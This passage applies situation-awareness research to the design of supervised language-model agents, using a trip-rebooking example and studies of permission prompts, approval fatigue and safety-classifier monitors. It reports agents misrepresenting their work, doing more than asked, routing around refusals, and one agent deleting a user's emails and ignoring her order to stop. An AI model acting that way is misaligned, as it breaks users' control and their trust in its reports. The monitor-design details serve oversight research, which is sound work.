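Heikoop and colleagues had nine people drive a Tesla on Autopilot along British motorways. Their workload averaged only 19 out of 100, and they pressed a button for 88% of the bridges they passed under. These are good results for routine driving, but a driver can spot bridges reliably and still not notice that the car has stopped steering. A designer with similar results should look for the following signs that operators would cope badly with a failure:

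- Operators respond to alarms but rarely to the quieter messages that come before them.
- They recover from a problem but give the wrong reason for it, as the driver at the motorway exit did.
- They can repeat what the display shows but cannot say what the automation will do next.
- Someone else, such as a colleague or safety driver, often notices the problem first.
- They catch the second and third failures in a test after missing the first.
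- They step in less often as the months pass, although the automation needs help as often as before.
- They regard frequent failures as harmless. In a survey of 121 Tesla owners that Heikoop and colleagues cite, failures such as not detecting lanes were common, but the owners did not see them as risky.

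## Applying the principles to language-model agents acting for users

Unlike the drivers in these tests, who sat in the car they supervised, someone who gives a task to a language-model agent may be in another room or asleep while it runs. The agent is a text-generating model that can use tools, which are operations on other software such as searching for flights, reading an email or making a payment. After the user types a request, the agent plans the work, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, continuing until it judges the task complete. It may start other agents to do parts of the work. It reports back to the user minutes or hours later.

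Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. On average, the agent took about ten actions and wrote 2,400 words for each instruction. At 240 words a minute, a user would need ten minutes to read that much.

Suppose a traveller has a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday, a hotel room for three nights and a flight home on Friday. Her meeting there moves from Wednesday to Thursday. She tells an agent, "My Lisbon meeting is now on Thursday at 10:00. Rebook my trip and pay for it."

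### How this differs from a cockpit

The traveller has had no training with the agent. In Anthropic's data, 15% of sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users who had at least intermediate knowledge. A model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so these figures are approximate.

The task a user gives an agent is open-ended. A pilot and an autopilot's designer agree on what a normal approach looks like, but a user who tells an agent to "rebook my trip" hasn't said whether she would pay €200 more for a direct flight or mind coming home on Saturday.

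An agent's statement that it has cancelled the old room is generated text, not a measurement like an altimeter reading, and may be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, includes cases in which agents misrepresented what they had done. It points out that users must either rely on the agent's report or inspect the record of its actions themselves.

Finally, agents often run unwatched. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This may be because they were watching more skilfully, but it may also be because users who have switched off approval prompts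 can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead.

Researchers who study agents have begun to draw on Endsley's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) both cite her 1995 theory and her navigation experiment with Kiris. But most of her evidence comes from people sitting at a display, so it can suggest a design for the trip agent without showing that the design works.

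### What the agent does alone

Endsley's first principle would rule out using an agent to change one date on one website, because a button is enough. An agent is easier to justify for this trip, because the flights, the room and the meeting depend on one another and the traveller would otherwise have to compare several websites.

Under the second principle, the agent searches, compares and fills in forms, and the traveller decides what kind of trip she wants. Claude Code's users already divide work roughly this way. Anthropic estimates that they make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The estimate does not measure whether this division keeps users aware of the agent's work.

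Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, also wanted this division. They wanted to hand over procedural work but make hard-to-reverse decisions themselves, and they were frustrated when an agent chose among several reasonable options without asking.

The trip agent should therefore offer a few flights with their arrival times, prices and refund terms, instead of recommending one. Once the traveller has chosen, the agent can criticise her choice. If she picks the last flight on Wednesday, it might point out that the hotel's reception closes before she would arrive. This approach follows Endsley's advice to combine the strengths of person and machine, and the case for it comes from other kinds of decision support.

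The evidence for Endsley's warning about cues is more direct. People supervising the website agents focused on the path the agent was taking and became less aware of the rest of the page. A traveller watching an agent fill in a booking form could easily miss a box the airline had pre-ticked to add insurance. The agent should list every extra included in the price, and it should not highlight one flight before the traveller has looked at the others.

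### Reviewing the plan

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft prototype in which the agent writes its plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps, and the agent does not begin until she accepts them. For the trip, the plan might be:

1. Read the airline's and hotel's confirmations and Thursday's calendar entry.
2. Find flights out on Wednesday and back on Saturday, and ask you to choose.
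3. Reserve a room for the new dates that you can cancel free of charge.
4. Ask you, then change the flights and pay. Spend no more than €150 on the whole trip.
5. Cancel the old room after the airline confirms the new flights.
6. Draft an email to the client, and ask you before sending it.

This order lets her go back to her original trip without losing anything until step 4. If the agent cancelled the old room first and then found no flights, she would have lost the room for no benefit.

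In an hour-long study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. They often edited the agent's plans, usually to add preferences that were not available to it. They also tried to change plans after the work had started, with mixed success. People used and liked plan review, but the study had no comparison group without it, so it does not show that the feature improved their awareness.

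Mozannar and colleagues also tested the whole system with a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each task. Task completion rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of this gain came from the simulated user supplying an answer when the agent had none. The simulated user never gets bored or distracted, so the test provides little evidence about whether people stay aware.

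People seem to give plans more thought than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts. The difference is suggestive, but it may also arise because people expect to revise plans and most individual commands are harmless.

An accepted plan is also a queue of tasks and can go out of date. Before changing the flights, the agent should check that the price and the meeting time are still the same. If either has changed, it should go back to her and explain what changed.

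### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Each person faced one surprise, so the study works as an unusually large first-failure test.

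Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving one harmless request after another, would produce this decline. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

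Anthropic was testing its own product and made auto mode the default for several subscription plans that August. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. An earlier evaluation, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company acknowledged that a user who reviews every action carefully might be worse off relying on the classifier.

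*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests why people stop reading prompts. Software practitioners in the study described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect only habit or fatigue.

Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80, the agent was running with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. A request to run a script named "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

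The trip agent's prompt should therefore describe the effect and whether the traveller can undo it: "Change your flights to Wednesday 17:10 and Saturday 12:30, and pay €86. You cannot undo this, because the airline will resell your old seats."

The traveller needs more options than approving or rejecting a change. Several of Magentic-UI's users wanted a third choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents typically look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If the traveller rejects the €86 change, the agent might try to pay with her air miles instead. She could use buttons such as "Different flight", "Different payment" and "Stop rebooking" to tell the agent what she had refused.

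### Counting the prompts before and after grouping

Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, carries out those that never are without asking, and has a model judge the rest. Users mostly agreed that it should ask about payments, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

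The table applies a similar rule to the trip, with invented numbers of actions.

| Consequence | Actions | Prompts if the agent asks every time | Prompts after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the confirmations, the calendar entry and booking websites | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Makes changes she can undo free of charge, such as reserving the new room | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Changes the flights, pays and gives up the old room | 4 | 4 | 1 |
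| Sends messages in her name | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 38 | 2 |

The traveller also accepts the plan and chooses a flight, so she makes four decisions instead of 40. The grouped prompt has to list everything it covers, or she may approve the new flights without realising she is also giving up the room.

Fewer permission prompts do not necessarily mean better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, and another had a model review the actions. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing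 private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show exactly why the rules did worse. It also involved no real money.

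The result exposes a gap in the trip table. A rule about spending money cannot distinguish the fare she asked the agent to pay from travel insurance she never mentioned. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had the same problem with agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. The trip agent should check each payment against the accepted plan, as well as checking its type, and mark any departure with a note such as "Not in your plan: travel insurance, €24." Yan's experiment did not test prompts that show this comparison, so a designer would have to check that it helps.

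### Autonomy levels and permission modes

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. Applied to the trip, they would look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the traveller takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the trip, and the agent fills in a form when she tells it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | She rebooks the flights while the agent rebooks the hotel, and she can take over its part |
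| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the flights and needs her only for a password, a problem it cannot solve or an important approval |
| 5 | Observer | She can watch the agent or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still consult its user often. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their levels to assess companies' agents. As with levels of automation, a single number can hide important detail. In the design above, for example, the traveller is a consultant when she chooses a flight and an approver when the agent pays. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to keep approvers from agreeing without checking.

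Users need to know what the agent may do at any moment, which depends on its permission mode. Three modes would be enough for the trip:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | When she might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Look only | Read and search | She is still deciding whether to go |
| Ask before booking | Also make changes she can undo free of charge | Normal use |
| Book within limits | Also change bookings and pay, up to a total and for one trip | She will be on a flight or in a meeting |

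None of these studies compared agents with few modes to agents with many, so the case for limiting modes is an analogy with cockpits and cars. But Claude Code shows that similar traps can arise. Users can create standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, nearly half of its active command-line users had rules broad enough to let almost any program run. Auto mode suspends those broad rules so that the classifier can check the commands, and they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches back to manual approval to be more careful could therefore have some commands run with no check.

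Under the principle of consistency, the trip agent's "ask" should mean the same thing in every mode, and "stop" should stop every agent working on the trip, including any the main agent has started, such as one for flights and another for hotels. The €150 limit has to apply to these agents' combined spending, because two agents with separate €150 limits could spend €300.

Instructions can also lose their context as they pass between agents. Anthropic's engineers found that a task looks fully authorised to the agent that receives it, because the main agent's instruction appears where the user's normally would. Their classifier therefore checks the work when the main agent hands it over and again when the results come back.

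Mode changes need particular care when the user is away. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has more to do, although she didn't request the change, and she won't see a label on an unattended screen. The trip agent should send a notification to her phone, such as "Now asking before booking. The next payment would take the total to €190, and your limit is €150. I have paid nothing since 11:20."

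If the traveller does not reply, the agent should keep the original flights and tell her when the offer expires. Only she should be able to switch it to a mode with more authority. "Book within limits" should end with the trip, so that the permission does not carry over to her next one.

### What the agent reports on its return

An agent can finish a task smoothly and still get it wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and felt highly confident when they did. Those who missed a fault had run general checks that could not have revealed it, or had misread evidence of it.

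In earlier interviews, 12 regular users of AI reported that they often recognised a lapse only afterwards. One became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Of the research on agents, these studies are the closest to Endsley's subject because they compare how aware people felt with what they caught. However, they mainly concern whether people detected faults in finished work, not whether they could have described what the agent was doing as it worked.

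A traveller's booking can have a valid confirmation number and the wrong arrival time. The number proves that the booking exists, but she needs to know whether it gets her to the meeting. The agent's report should therefore put the facts that could reveal a mistake, such as the arrival time and the meeting time, side by side.

| Part of the report | What the traveller sees | Where it comes from |
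|---|---|---|
| Result against request | Lands Wednesday 19:50; meeting Thursday 10:00 | Airline's record and her calendar |
| Money | €118 paid: €86 for flights and €32 for the room | Receipts |
| What she can still undo | Room: free cancellation until Monday 18:00. Flights: no | Booking terms |
| Choices made for her | Window seat, because there were no aisle seats left | Agent's account, with the seat map |
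| Changes to the plan | None | Comparison of the plan with the tool calls |
| Not done | Email to client drafted but not sent; insurance dates not checked | Agent's account |

Ordinary software should copy times and amounts directly from the airline, hotel and bank, so that the model cannot misstate them. Anthropic made a related choice for its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Its engineers worried that a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to allow a harmful action, and they got worse results in tests when they included the agent's messages and the tools' results. These tests do not show whether people also judge better without the agent's explanation.

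The rows on choices and unfinished work cover things that a list of actions leaves out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) identifies similar gaps in existing displays, such as information the agent looked for but did not find. In its study, 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's actions. The study was small and measured speed, so it cannot show how many errors people would catch in daily use.

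A short report also makes it easier to return to a task after looking away. Some of Magentic-UI's users had trouble working out what had happened while they were looking at another task, and two suggested a summary of each task's current state. But people may not act on even a clear record. One user decided to trust the agent's answer about aquarium prices even after noticing that the prices came from an unofficial website.

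### Whether limits should replace supervision

Some of this evidence supports the more radical conclusion that if people cannot keep up with agents, designers could restrict what an agent can do and make its actions reversible, instead of relying on people to catch its mistakes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people fall behind. The study followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which AI came to write about 90% of the company's proposed code changes. Proposals rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

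| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review seems to have stayed constant as the workload grew.

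The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This supports the view that the company could manage with less human review, but He and colleagues point out that the measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The study covered one company with professional reviewers and measured their output rather than their awareness.

For the traveller, limits could include a payment card that declines anything above €150 and giving the agent access to only her airline and hotel. These limits work whether or not she is paying attention. They have to operate outside the agent because it may not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

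A spending limit does not cap her losses, however, because cancelling a non-refundable €400 ticket puts no charge on the card. The software would also need to block cancelling any booking until a replacement exists.

Limits still leave people with work that requires awareness. Someone has to choose the limits, and most of Yan's participants put off that choice by selecting "ask". Limits also allow mistakes that fall within them. For example, a €110 change to flights in the wrong week would pass every check on the amount and the airline.

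Reversibility has a similar weakness, because someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. If the traveller first reads the report on Tuesday, she can no longer cancel the new room free of charge. She has to know about irreversible actions before the agent takes them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request that arrives after an irreversible action a notification rather than control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that a person in the loop provides no real control if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives too late, though it accepts that read-only steps may not need to interrupt her.

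The traveller therefore doesn't have to follow all 38 actions, but she needs to understand the plan, the irreversible step and the result. Limits can cover much of what happens in between. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer says he leaves three or four sessions running and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams. This is a customer's story on a vendor's website, but it shows a user saving close attention for work that affects other people.

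A designer could test this division by giving travellers a version of the agent that once proposes a flight landing after the meeting starts. The designer would then record how many travellers notice before they approve the payment, how many notice from the report while they can still cancel the room, and how many find out only after they arrive in Lisbon.
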